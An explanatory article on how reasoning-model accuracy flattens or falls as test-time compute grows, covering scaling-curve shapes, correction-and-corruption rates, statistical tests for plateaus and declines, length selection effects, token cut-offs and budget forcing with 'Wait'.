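# Diminishing returns and performance regression in test-time compute scaling for reasoning models

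## What it means for accuracy to flatten or fall as a model computes longer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it gives its answer. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in late 2024. The steps help a model break up a complex task, notice its own mistakes and change its approach, as Ruiloba Portilla explains in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). Writing them adds to the model's test-time compute, which is the computation a trained model uses while it answers, as distinct from the computation used to train it. An operator can vary test-time compute from one request to the next without changing the model.

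Developers pay for more test-time compute because it often gives better answers. As the amount grows, though, accuracy may rise more slowly, stop rising, or fall. A fall is also called performance regression, using "regression" in the software sense of a working system getting worse rather than the statistical sense.

### Ways of adding computation

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls a method sequential if later computation builds on earlier computation, and parallel if the computations run independently. Longer thinking is sequential. One way to control its length is budget forcing, in which software ends the thinking early by inserting the marker that closes the thinking stage, or extends it by blocking that marker and, usually, appending the word "Wait". Revision is also sequential, because the model receives its previous answer and produces another. Parallel methods draw several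 answers to the same question and choose one, such as the most common.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) adds hybrids of the two and an internal kind, which changes how much computation happens inside the network without changing the number of samples or written steps. Looped models are an example of the internal kind. They apply the same layers repeatedly, and an operator can run them for more passes than they made in training.

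Commercial providers offer a simpler control, the effort setting. Anthropic describes it as controlling how many tokens (words or pieces of words) its Claude models use in a response. OpenAI has a similar setting, with values that range from "none" to "max" depending on the model. Neither setting fixes the number of tokens, so two problems at the same setting can receive very different amounts of computation. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a Claude model at medium effort might skip thinking on a simple query, while "max" puts no constraint on the length of its thinking.

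### The scaling curve and its shapes

The budget is the amount of test-time compute that an experimenter allows or requests for one problem. An iteration is one added unit of that compute, which can be a forced continuation, a loop, a sample or a revision. The scaling curve A(c) plots accuracy A, the share of problems the model solves, against the budget c.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines accuracy for a stated model, procedure, set of tasks, environment, harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, limits and instructions) and budget. In a clean scaling curve, only the budget changes. The paper's budgets are ceilings that a run may not reach, so it reports the tokens and dollars actually spent alongside accuracy. Actual use matters when interpreting a flat curve, because if a model stops at 5,000 tokens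 whatever its budget, raising the budget from 10,000 to 20,000 doesn't test whether computing longer helps.

The marginal return is the change in accuracy from added compute. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, compute it in steps of 500 tokens, as A(c + 500) − A(c), where A(c) is the accuracy at c tokens. Its size and sign show whether accuracy is rising, flattening or falling.

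With diminishing returns, accuracy still rises, but each added unit of compute improves it less than the one before. On a plateau, accuracy stays within a stated small margin as the budget grows. The margin has to be part of the claim because accuracy on a finite set of problems always varies by chance, and only a statistical test can distinguish that variation from a real change. A decline means that average accuracy is lower at a larger budget than at a smaller one. A decline over the whole range of budgets tested is inverse scaling. Accuracy may also rise to a peak and then fall. The accuracies below, in percent, are invented to show each shape.

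| Shape | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 40 | 50 | 56 | 59 |
| Plateau (margin of 1 point) | 60 | 61 | 60 | 60 |
| Inverse scaling | 60 | 57 | 53 | 48 |
| Rise followed by a fall | 40 | 52 | 55 | 49 |

A claim that accuracy declines always compares two particular budgets. In the last row, accuracy falls by 6 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, but an experimenter who tried only the smallest and largest budgets would miss this loss and report a gain of 9 points.

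Zhou and colleagues report a curve of this last kind. They used budget forcing to test DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 60 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The evidence for this shape is weak. One problem in 60 is worth 1.7 points, so the fall is smaller than a single problem, yet they describe the runs as deterministic, which means accuracy should change only by whole problems. Their tally of changed answers also implies a net gain of 111 right answers on 60 problems, which is impossible.

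Writers do not consistently distinguish diminishing returns from a plateau or decline in accuracy. Ruiloba Portilla finds "diminishing returns" in models from every release period, but at one point uses the phrase for the budget beyond which scores level off or drop. Most of the curves in that analysis connect the average scores of the ten best models at each level of token use. The models in the top ten change along the curve, so a bend in it may not appear in any one model's scaling curve.

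The term "overthinking" is even less precise. Some authors use it when a model wastes computation on a question it has already answered, while Zhou and colleagues use it when a model reasons longer and abandons a right answer. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 warns that maximum effort may show diminishing returns and "can be prone to overthinking" on simpler tasks, but customers cannot tell from this warning whether to expect a larger bill or worse answers.

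### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Published scaling curves often have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens is as wide as the step from 8,000 to 16,000. A straight rising line on such a chart already means diminishing returns per token, even though it looks like steady progress.

Suppose accuracy rises by 5 points with every doubling of the token budget. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens uses 1,000 more tokens, while going from 8,000 to 16,000 uses 8,000 more for the same gain, so each added token raises accuracy by an eighth as much on average. This relationship is a straight line when accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of compute, c. It has the form A(c) = a + b ln c, with a and b constant. Accuracy gained per unit of compute is b/c, which halves whenever the budget doubles.

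Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that constant progress along the lines in OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, its early reasoning models, needs exponentially growing compute. The essay compares these charts with brute-force results, obtained by running a model up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best answer. Those curves also looked fairly straight between about 20% and 80% accuracy, so a straight line cannot show on its own that longer reasoning works better than repeated attempts. The logarithmic axis also makes large differences in compute look small. On the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1. The two systems' compute ranges did not overlap, so the chart allowed no like-for-like comparison.

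Accuracy cannot keep rising in a straight line, because it cannot pass 100%. Over a wide enough range of compute the curve is S-shaped, and it flattens near the top partly because few unsolved problems remain in the benchmark. Accuracy can also flatten well below 100%. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes how this happens with parallel sampling. Once a model has solved the easy problems, each further one often takes exponentially more compute, so accuracy levels off at any practical compute budget. Such a plateau is established only for the range tested, and a budget a hundred times larger might still raise the score.

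### Gains and losses at each iteration

Running out of solvable problems can flatten a curve, but it cannot make one fall. For accuracy to fall, the model must give up right answers that it had at the smaller budget. The simplest account of how this happens tracks two rates. Suppose that at each iteration the model corrects a wrong answer with probability g and spoils a right one with probability l. Accuracy after the next iteration is then the share of right answers that survive plus the share of wrong answers that the model corrects:

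A(t+1) = A(t)(1 − l) + (1 − A(t))g

For a single step with measured rates, this is true by definition, as Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption*. It becomes a theory only if we assume that g and l stay the same from one iteration to the next. Accuracy then rises if it is below g/(g + l), falls if it is above, and stops changing at that value because gains and losses cancel.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and, in each iteration, corrects 10% of its wrong answers (g = 0.10) and spoils 5% of its right ones (l = 0.05). If it starts with 500 right answers, it corrects 50 and spoils 25, so it ends the first iteration with 525 right. If it starts with 800 right answers, it corrects only 20 of its 200 wrong answers and spoils 40 right ones, so it drops to 780.

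| Iterations | Start at 0.50 | Start at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.780 |
| 2 | 0.546 | 0.763 |
| 5 | 0.593 | 0.726 |
| 10 | 0.634 | 0.693 |
| 20 | 0.660 | 0.672 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The first column of accuracies shows diminishing returns, with accuracy rising more and more slowly until it plateaus. In the second column, accuracy falls and levels off at the same value. At that plateau, the model still corrects about 33 wrong answers and makes about 33 correct ones wrong in every iteration, so average accuracy can stay flat while many individual answers change.

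It can also cover none. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked models to revise their answers once, without any new information, and found both cases on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before and 533 after, with no answer gained or lost, because the procedure almost always kept the original. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 to 1,216, with 27 gained and 31 lost. (Many of its reasoning traces hit a token limit, so those counts describe reasoning cut short.)

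A model that starts with high accuracy is more likely to lose accuracy as it computes longer, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. Under Reitich's break-even condition, accuracy rises only if g, the share of wrong answers corrected, exceeds l × A/(1 − A), where l is the share of right answers spoiled and A is the starting accuracy. The multiplier A/(1 − A) is 3 when A is 0.75 and 19 when A is 0.95. At 0.95, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers loses accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

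Two of Zhang's results show the effect in real models. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the larger model. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose 25.5 points from 17.4%, which was far below its break-even point of about 65%. The larger model's accuracy fell 1.1 points from 89.3%, which was a little above its break-even point of about 87%. Because the tasks differ, these results are weak evidence of which model revises better, but they show that starting accuracy can matter more than the rates at which a model corrects and spoils answers. Across Zhang's 29 open models, always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Zhang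 notes that reasoning models are especially at risk of losing accuracy this way because they already answer most questions correctly.

Whether the rates hold steady over many iterations has to be tested. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) estimates them from one round of revision and uses them to predict accuracy over five rounds, with eight models and eight datasets. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. Accuracy also converged to the same final value from different starting values, as the formula requires. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) derives the same formula and tests the accuracy limit it predicts on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the predicted limits differed from the observed ones by 2.88 points on average.

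Constant rates are plausible in the 2025 experiments because each round gave the model only the previous answer, with no record of how many rounds had come before. In one long chain of thought, the model can use all its earlier text, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the rates stay constant in that case.

### Why constant rates cannot produce a peak

The recurrence has a solution that shows which curves it allows. Writing A* for the limit g/(g + l),

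A(t) − A* = (1 − g − l)^t × (A(0) − A*)

In the worked example, 1 − g − l is 0.85, so each iteration leaves 85% of the remaining distance to the limit. When g + l is below 1, this multiplier is positive, so the distance shrinks without changing sign, and accuracy that starts below the limit rises towards it without ever falling. When g + l is above 1, accuracy alternates between values above and below the limit. With g = 0.8 and l = 0.5, for instance, it goes from 0.50 to 0.65 and then to 0.605. This pattern requires a model that changes its answers extremely often.

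A sustained rise followed by a sustained fall therefore has to have another cause, which may be that the rates change between iterations. Suppose the model that started at 0.50 reaches 0.546 after two iterations, and l then rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The next iteration lowers accuracy to 0.510, and the new limit is 0.40. Some evidence supports a change in this direction. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models check their own answers in repeated rounds of correction, and found them less and less able to recognise the right answers that were still in the loop. Accuracy can also peak on a benchmark that mixes different kinds of problem, even if the rates for each kind stay constant, because quick gains on one kind can come before slow losses on another.

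## How to tell a plateau from a decline in the data

Measured scaling curves contain noise that the formulas above leave out. The accuracy measured at each budget depends on which problems the benchmark contains and, because reasoning models usually choose their words partly at random, on which answers the model gives in that run. When accuracy drops from 50% to 47% at a larger budget, an experimenter has to rule out first chance and then other causes before attributing the drop to the extra computation.

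### Work out the sampling error

If a model solves each of n independent problems with probability p, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value. At 50% accuracy, this margin is 18 percentage points for one run on the 30 problems in one year's AIME, and 4.4 points for one run on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

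The margin of error is wider for a change in accuracy than for a single score, because both scores contain error. If the attempts at each budget are independent, it is √2 times as large, or 6.2 points on 500 problems. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that even on a few thousand items, a 2-point gap is often within the noise.

An experimenter can turn the formula round to find how many attempts a given change requires:

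n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies at the two budgets. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

| True accuracy at the two budgets | Independent attempts needed at each budget |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 47% | 4,350 |
| 50% and 49% | 39,200 |

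Detecting a 3-point fall therefore takes roughly 4,400 attempts per budget. Running 30 problems 145 times each produces about that many, but the attempts are not independent. They can be used to estimate the model's accuracy on those 30 problems precisely, but its accuracy on other problems much less so.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of problems, from prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the model's answers. Prediction noise was usually larger in its model comparisons, so averaging several answers to each problem can make much smaller differences detectable. The error bar must still count each problem, not each answer, as one observation. Published error bars may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in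 typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Compare the same problems at both budgets

Most experiments on test-time compute give the model the same problems at every budget. This allows a more sensitive comparison, which counts gained problems (solved only at the larger budget) and lost problems (solved only at the smaller one). It leaves out problems with the same result at both budgets because they don't show the direction of the change.

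McNemar's test applies this idea. If the extra computation made no difference, each problem whose result changed would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. In both rows of this invented example, accuracy on 500 problems falls from 50% to 47%.

| | Gained | Lost | Change in accuracy | 95% interval for the change | p-value |
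|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few answers change | 10 | 25 | −3 points | −5.3 to −0.7 | 0.017 |
| Many answers change | 100 | 115 | −3 points | −8.7 to +2.7 | 0.34 |

Only the first row is good evidence of a decline. A test that used only the two accuracies would give 0.34 for both rows. The counts also give the rates from the previous section. In the first row, the model corrects 4% of its wrong answers and changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones.

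Because a model's answers are partly random, it will solve slightly different problems on each run, even at the same budget. An experimenter can measure this effect by running the smaller budget twice and counting the problems gained and lost. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check, a null test on two samples from the same model. If the two runs also differ by about 100 gains and 100 losses, the second row is what randomness alone would produce.

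With several answers per problem, the experimenter can subtract each problem's accuracy at the smaller budget from its accuracy at the larger one, then take the mean and standard error of these differences across problems. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends working from question-level differences.

### Choose the budgets before seeing the curve

Measuring a decline from the highest point on a curve to its end exaggerates the decline, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at every budget, and an experimenter makes an independent run on 500 problems at each of ten budgets. The highest score will average 53.4% and the last score 50%, so a flat curve will show an average apparent decline of 3.4 points. With 30 problems, the average is 14 points. Reusing the same problems at every budget reduces this effect but does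 not remove it.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) use this comparison as their main measure in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They cut each chain of thought about every 256 tokens and have the model answer 16 times from each stopping point. They define "accuracy degradation" as the highest accuracy at any stopping point minus the accuracy at the end. It averages 9.03 points across six models and four groups of benchmarks.

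The measure cannot be negative, and it averages above zero even for a model that loses nothing. If a chain had a constant 50% chance of giving a right answer at each of 30 stopping points, and 16 answers were sampled at each point, the best set of 16 would average about 75% correct, an apparent loss of 25 points. Most chains are less uncertain, and the noise is small when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The average loss was 1.83 points on MATH-500 and 16.98 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Greater uncertainty on GPQA-Diamond would produce this pattern through noise alone, but a model may also be more likely to lose right answers when it is uncertain, so the 9.03 points are best read as an upper estimate.

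An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing the two budgets before the run, or by using half of the answers to locate the peak and the other half to measure the fall from it.

### State a margin before claiming a plateau

A p-value of 0.34 does not show that accuracy stayed the same. In the second row of the table of gained and lost problems, the data are compatible with both a fall of almost 9 points and a rise of almost 3. Small experiments produce many non-significant results, so a researcher who reads each one as a plateau is more likely to find plateaus when testing fewer problems.

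A plateau needs an equivalence test. The experimenter first states the largest change that would be too small to matter, then calculates a 90% interval for the change. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides, the data support a plateau. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.)

Zhang's counts for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 1,319 arithmetic problems, 27 gained and 31 lost, give a change of −0.3 points with a 90% interval from −1.3 to +0.6. This establishes a plateau if the margin is 2 points, but not if it is 1. In the invented example with 215 changed answers, even an observed change of zero would leave an interval extending 4.8 points either way, too wide for a 2-point margin. On a very large benchmark, a fall of half a point can be statistically significant and still lie inside the margin. The decline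 is then real but smaller than the experimenter said would matter.

Finding no significant effect can be very different from finding no effect, as a study of stock prediction shows. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) gave three models (DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) information about 100 American stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. The models scored the stocks, and a fixed rule bought the ten with the highest scores and bet against the ten with the lowest. Chen and Wang compared low reasoning effort with no reasoning, or with minimal reasoning for Gemini, whose interface cannot guarantee that reasoning is off. They made this comparison for each model with numerical data, with news, and with news that hid the companies' identities. In all nine comparisons, the 95% interval for the change in return included zero.

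Before the tests, Chen and Wang set 0.25 basis points a day as the smallest gain worth having (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). They would report a benefit if the whole interval lay above that threshold, harm if it lay below zero, and "no material benefit" if a one-sided upper bound fell below the threshold. They would treat any other result as inconclusive, and all nine results fell into that category. GPT-5.6 Luna's estimate for news with hidden identities was +0.04, almost exactly zero, but its interval ran from −4.3 to +4.4, more than 17 times the threshold in each direction.

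The experiment could not have settled the matter at that threshold, because it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least 6.2 to 19.2 basis points a day, depending on the comparison. The models made 808,800 predictions, but stocks move together and positions overlap from day to day, so the analysis rested on 241 daily returns. Chen and Wang say that their inconclusive results are not evidence of equivalence. They still recommend the lower effort as a default, because higher effort certainly costs more and may not improve results.

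One of their follow-up tests did show harm. They ran the models three times on a sample of 48 days, and low effort reduced DeepSeek's return on news with hidden identities by 9.0 basis points a day, with an interval from −16.2 to −1.8. The return fell in all three runs, but the runs covered the same days, so their agreement doesn't show that the effect holds on other days. The full-year estimate for the same comparison was slightly positive. The interval implies a p-value of about 0.015, which would not be significant after correcting for the nine such comparisons in the follow-up. The result is weak evidence of a general decline, but it is a reason to test again on other days.

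### A published rule for labelling curves

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) labels a trend positive or inverse only if accuracy changes by more than 2 points and the confidence intervals do not overlap. It labels a change of less than 2 points flat, and a larger change with overlapping intervals noisy. For a task scored by root mean square error instead of accuracy, the threshold is 0.05. The paper's table also has a symbol for "saturated", which the caption does not define.

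The rule specifies a margin and includes a label for inconclusive results. A 4-point fall with overlapping intervals counts as noisy, not as a decline or a plateau. The rule is also stricter than it looks, because when two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the scores differ by 2.8 standard errors of the difference. That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006 if the scores are independent. At that error rate, chance would produce an average of about 0.5 false trends across the 90 combinations of task, model and method that Gema and colleagues label.

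This strict rule misses real declines because it ignores the pairing of problems across budgets. In the invented example with 10 gained and 25 lost problems, the separate intervals are 45.6% to 54.4% at the smaller budget and 42.6% to 51.4% at the larger one. They overlap widely, so the rule would label the fall noisy even though McNemar's test detects it.

The "flat" label has the opposite weakness, since it depends only on the observed change and requires no interval. Gema and colleagues ran one of the tasks, a set of 200 logic puzzles, three times at each budget. If accuracy were near 50% and all 600 attempts were independent, a 1-point fall would have an interval from about −7 to +5. The rule would call that flat, but an equivalence test with a 2-point margin would not. The "inverse" label is more reliable than the "flat" label.

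A single label also describes a curve poorly when the curve changes direction. The table labels Claude Opus 4's trend on the logic puzzles as positive, but the text reports that its accuracy rose, fell and then recovered. The text also doesn't always follow the rule. The table labels DeepSeek-R1's result on the same puzzles as noisy, but the discussion calls it "pronounced inverse scaling".

### Assign the budget instead of sorting answers by length

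Statistical tests can show that longer answers are less accurate without showing that length caused the lower accuracy. Whether the results support a causal claim depends largely on whether the experimenter assigned each problem a computation budget or let answer length vary and sorted the answers by length afterwards.

Observed answer lengths are misleading when they come from different problems, because hard problems produce both longer answers and more wrong ones. Comparing several answers to the same problem removes this difference in difficulty, but some attempts still happen to go better than others. An attempt that starts with a good idea may finish quickly, while an early mistake may cause another attempt both to run for thousands of tokens and to end in a wrong answer.

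Gema and colleagues used both methods. In one, they requested the same reasoning budget for every question and compared accuracy across budgets. In the other, they had the model answer each question five times with no requested budget, ranked the answers by length, and compared accuracy across ranks. On the logic puzzles, none of the nine models showed an inverse trend between accuracy and assigned budget, but all nine showed one between accuracy and observed length. They suggest that models allocate their own reasoning badly, but the results fit equally well with long attempts being the ones that had already gone wrong.

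Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, also ranked five answers per question by length, for QwQ, LIMO and several versions of DeepSeek-R1 on four mathematics and science benchmarks. The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest but were not consistently more accurate, and were sometimes less accurate. Among questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, the correct solutions were shorter on average for every model and benchmark, and the gap was wider for weaker models.

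*Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected many more answers, 128 per problem. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems from the AMC, an easier competition than the AIME, and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, on the 2025 AIME. Longer answers were less accurate, both across the dataset and within individual problems. When the researchers read answers of different lengths to the same problem, the long ones typically contained a serious early mistake, such as a wrong method or too much analysis of the problem's assumptions.

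Wang and colleagues then took wrong answers, kept the first 20, 40, 60 or 80% of each, and had the model continue from there. For most of these answers, continuing from only the first 20% was already much less accurate than starting afresh. This supports the view that the model usually goes wrong early and the answer grows long afterwards. However, because all the beginnings came from wrong answers, the sample favours bad starts, and the experiment cannot show how often an ordinary long answer contains one.

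Another way to separate length from the quality of an attempt is to hold the solution's plan fixed. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy in freely sampled answers from Qwen3-4B. The correlation was about zero among answers that followed the same plan and differed only in how many words they used.

Some of what makes an answer long may still reduce accuracy. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers per question from ten reasoning models and subtracted each question's average before looking for correlations. Shorter answers were more accurate in most models, but the share of steps in abandoned branches predicted errors more consistently than length did. When they removed failed branches from wrong chains of thought and let the model continue, accuracy rose substantially.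 The failed branches were therefore affecting the reasoning that followed, which a pure selection effect would not explain. Because the edit changes the content of the reasoning as well as its length, it is evidence against keeping failed branches in the chain of thought rather than against thinking for longer.

The relationship between length and accuracy also depends on difficulty. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted questions by how often three Qwen3 models solved them. On questions a model solved more than 75% of the time, accuracy stayed high at nearly every length, with a slight drop for unusually long answers. On questions it solved at most 25% of the time, accuracy stayed low at every length. Length mattered mainly for the questions in between, where accuracy peaked near the average length of a correct answer and was lower for much shorter or much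 longer answers.

Part of this pattern follows from the method. When a model almost always or almost never solves a question, there is little variation in accuracy for length to explain. He and colleagues also measured each length relative to the correct answers to the same question, so the correct answers gather around the middle of the scale by construction. The finding does not establish that the middle length caused the success, but it is still useful for designing an experiment because it shows where accuracy has room to change.

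A related error comes from measuring accuracy only among the chains of thought that are still running. Suppose four chains are running and three have the right answer, for an accuracy of 75%. If two of those three finish, only one of the remaining two is right, so accuracy among the running chains falls to 50% although no answer has changed.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate the two effects. Let M(T) be the accuracy, at budget T, of chains that are still running. Between T and a larger budget T′,

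M(T′) − M(T) = [accuracy at T′ − accuracy at T, for chains still running at T′] + [accuracy at T of chains still running at T′ − accuracy at T of all chains still running at T]

The first bracket follows the same chains over time, so it measures how further reasoning changed their answers. The second measures the effect of other chains finishing. Zhou, Rong and Lin forced an answer every 512 tokens without disturbing the main chain, and added up the changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens on MATH-500.

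| Model | Change among running chains | Change within the same chains | Effect of chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 points | +8.5 points | −16.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 points | +20.0 points | −24.4 points |

The apparent decline hides an improvement in both models. The two effects had the same signs in four other models, although overall accuracy among the running chains rose in one of them. In a longer test, up to 16,384 tokens, accuracy within the same chains rose by 7.9 points, with an interval from −4.4 to +21.8, so the improvement is less certain at that length.

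Zhou, Rong and Lin also directly tested the effect of further reasoning. They took the first right answer the 1.5B model reached in each chain within 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the chain ended, and sampled four new continuations from each of these 379 answers. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2), with the losses mostly on a few problems. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the right answer. The 3.6-point figure leaves out wrong answers that more reasoning corrects, so it estimates how often continuing spoils a right answer, not the net decline in accuracy.

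### Check for full marks and cut-off answers

A curve can flatten because scores have reached the benchmark's maximum. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents ReviveBench, in which coding agents rebuild thirteen kinds of industrial software from written specifications. All eight models tested earned full marks on two of the thirteen tasks, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which passed no others. More computation cannot raise a perfect score, so a plateau on those two tasks does not show whether it would help on other tasks.

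The same limit affects a benchmark that is only partly solved. If a model always solves 25 of 30 problems, only the other five can show a gain. It helps to report how many problems the model solves sometimes but not always. The highest possible score may also be below 100%, because grading programs contain mistakes. Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in their grading programs while building and checking their benchmark, and 24 of them rejected correct work.

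Cut-off answers are a more serious problem because they can produce a false decline. Evaluation software usually limits how many tokens a model may write. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a reasoning model that reaches the limit while still thinking never writes its answer and scores zero. A higher effort setting makes the model think longer, so it reaches the limit more often. The following figures are invented.

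| | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Answers cut off | 2% | 12% |
| Accuracy of finished answers | 70% | 75% |
| Overall accuracy, with cut-off answers scored as wrong | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Overall accuracy if every cut-off answer would have been right | 70.6% | 78.0% |

Overall accuracy seems to fall by 2.6 points, but the last row shows that the true change could be a large gain. To find the true change, the experimenter has to raise the limit and rerun the cut-off answers. Scoring only the finished answers does not solve the problem, because the unfinished ones tend to come from harder questions. If users will face the same limit, the lower score fairly measures what they will get, but it still does not show that longer thinking made the model's answers worse.

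A token limit that cuts off few answers on one benchmark may cut off many more on another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that a limit of 32,768 tokens cut off fewer than 1% of answers on MATH-500 for all eight models tested. On AIME problems, the same limit cut off 7 to 11% of answers from the four reasoning models. Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of the limit on AIME accuracy by varying it. Limits below about 16,000 tokens reduced accuracy markedly, while raising the limit above that made little difference. They therefore used 32,000 tokens in their other experiments and concluded that the limit was not the main reason longer answers did worse.

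Cut-offs also distort comparisons by observed length, because every unfinished answer is among the longest. In Zhou, Rong and Lin's experiment with the 1.5B model, a limit of 4,096 tokens stopped 41% of all chains. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points for each additional 512 tokens across all chains, but by only 2.4 points among those that ended on their own.

In agent tasks, the limit may be on time or on the number of turns (rounds in which the model acts and sees the result). Four of the thirteen reported runs of GLM-5.3 flash in Liu and colleagues' study ended at a three-hour limit, while no other model reached its time limit. In a separate trial, the same model's circuit simulator failed on all ten test circuits after 100 turns but passed the task with 200. The model's program for designing logic circuits still produced nothing usable after three hours with twice the usual turns, which left that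 failure unexplained. Liu and colleagues also found that their early runs of this model had no token limit, because the provider accepted the setting but silently ignored it. Before comparing scores, an experimenter therefore has to confirm from the recorded token counts that each limit was in force, and count how many runs reached it.

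## Making a model keep thinking by appending "Wait"

Budget forcing works because a language model generates each token based on all the text before it. When the software replaces the end-of-thinking marker with "Wait", the text reads like the start of a recheck, so the model often goes back over its work. The software can repeat this each time the model generates the marker. To end the thinking early, the software inserts the marker itself, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives its best answer so far.

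Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced this method in *s1* (January 2025). In their example, a model counts two "r"s in "raspberry" and produces the marker that ends its thinking. The software replaces that marker with "Wait", and the model rereads the question, counts again and answers three.

### The optimistic curve

The model in the example, s1-32B, is a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google Gemini model. When it stopped on its own, it solved 50.0% of the problems in the 2024 AIME. When the software blocked the marker twice and added "Wait" each time, it solved 53.3%. Its best score was 56.7%, and its accuracy had leveled off by the sixth "Wait". Blocking the marker too often could also send the model into repetitive loops.

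The exam has 30 problems, so these scores are 15, 16 and 17 correct answers. Even if the model gained two problems and lost none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.5. Budget forcing also raised accuracy from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500, and from 56.6% to 59.6% on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, which is six more correct answers. These results are compatible with a useful gain from "Wait" but too few to establish one.

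The added word made some difference. When the software blocked the marker twice without adding a word, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2% on MATH-500 and from 57.6% to 55.1% on GPQA Diamond. Adding "Hmm" gave the same scores as "Wait" on both benchmarks but produced one fewer correct answer on the AIME.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried limiting the same model's answer length by sampling answers to each AIME problem until one came in under a chosen limit. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. They suspect that the short answers were mostly attempts that had started well, which is the selection effect described in the previous section.

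### How much of the curve comes from cutting answers short

The last three points on the s1 curve come from appending "Wait", and the rest come from cutting the model's thinking short. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) tested the two procedures separately on the 2024 AIME, using the published outputs of s1 and four other models.

When answers were cut short, accuracy rose with the token limit in s1 and three of the four other models, two of which had no training on long chains of thought. The fourth, r1-distill-Qwen-32B, did not follow the instruction to stop. The two models without that training began to lose correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below their original output length, while s1 could still solve some problems with a third of its original output. This part of the curve shows that unfinished solutions are worse than finished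 ones, but it cannot show that a model gains by thinking past the point where it would have stopped.

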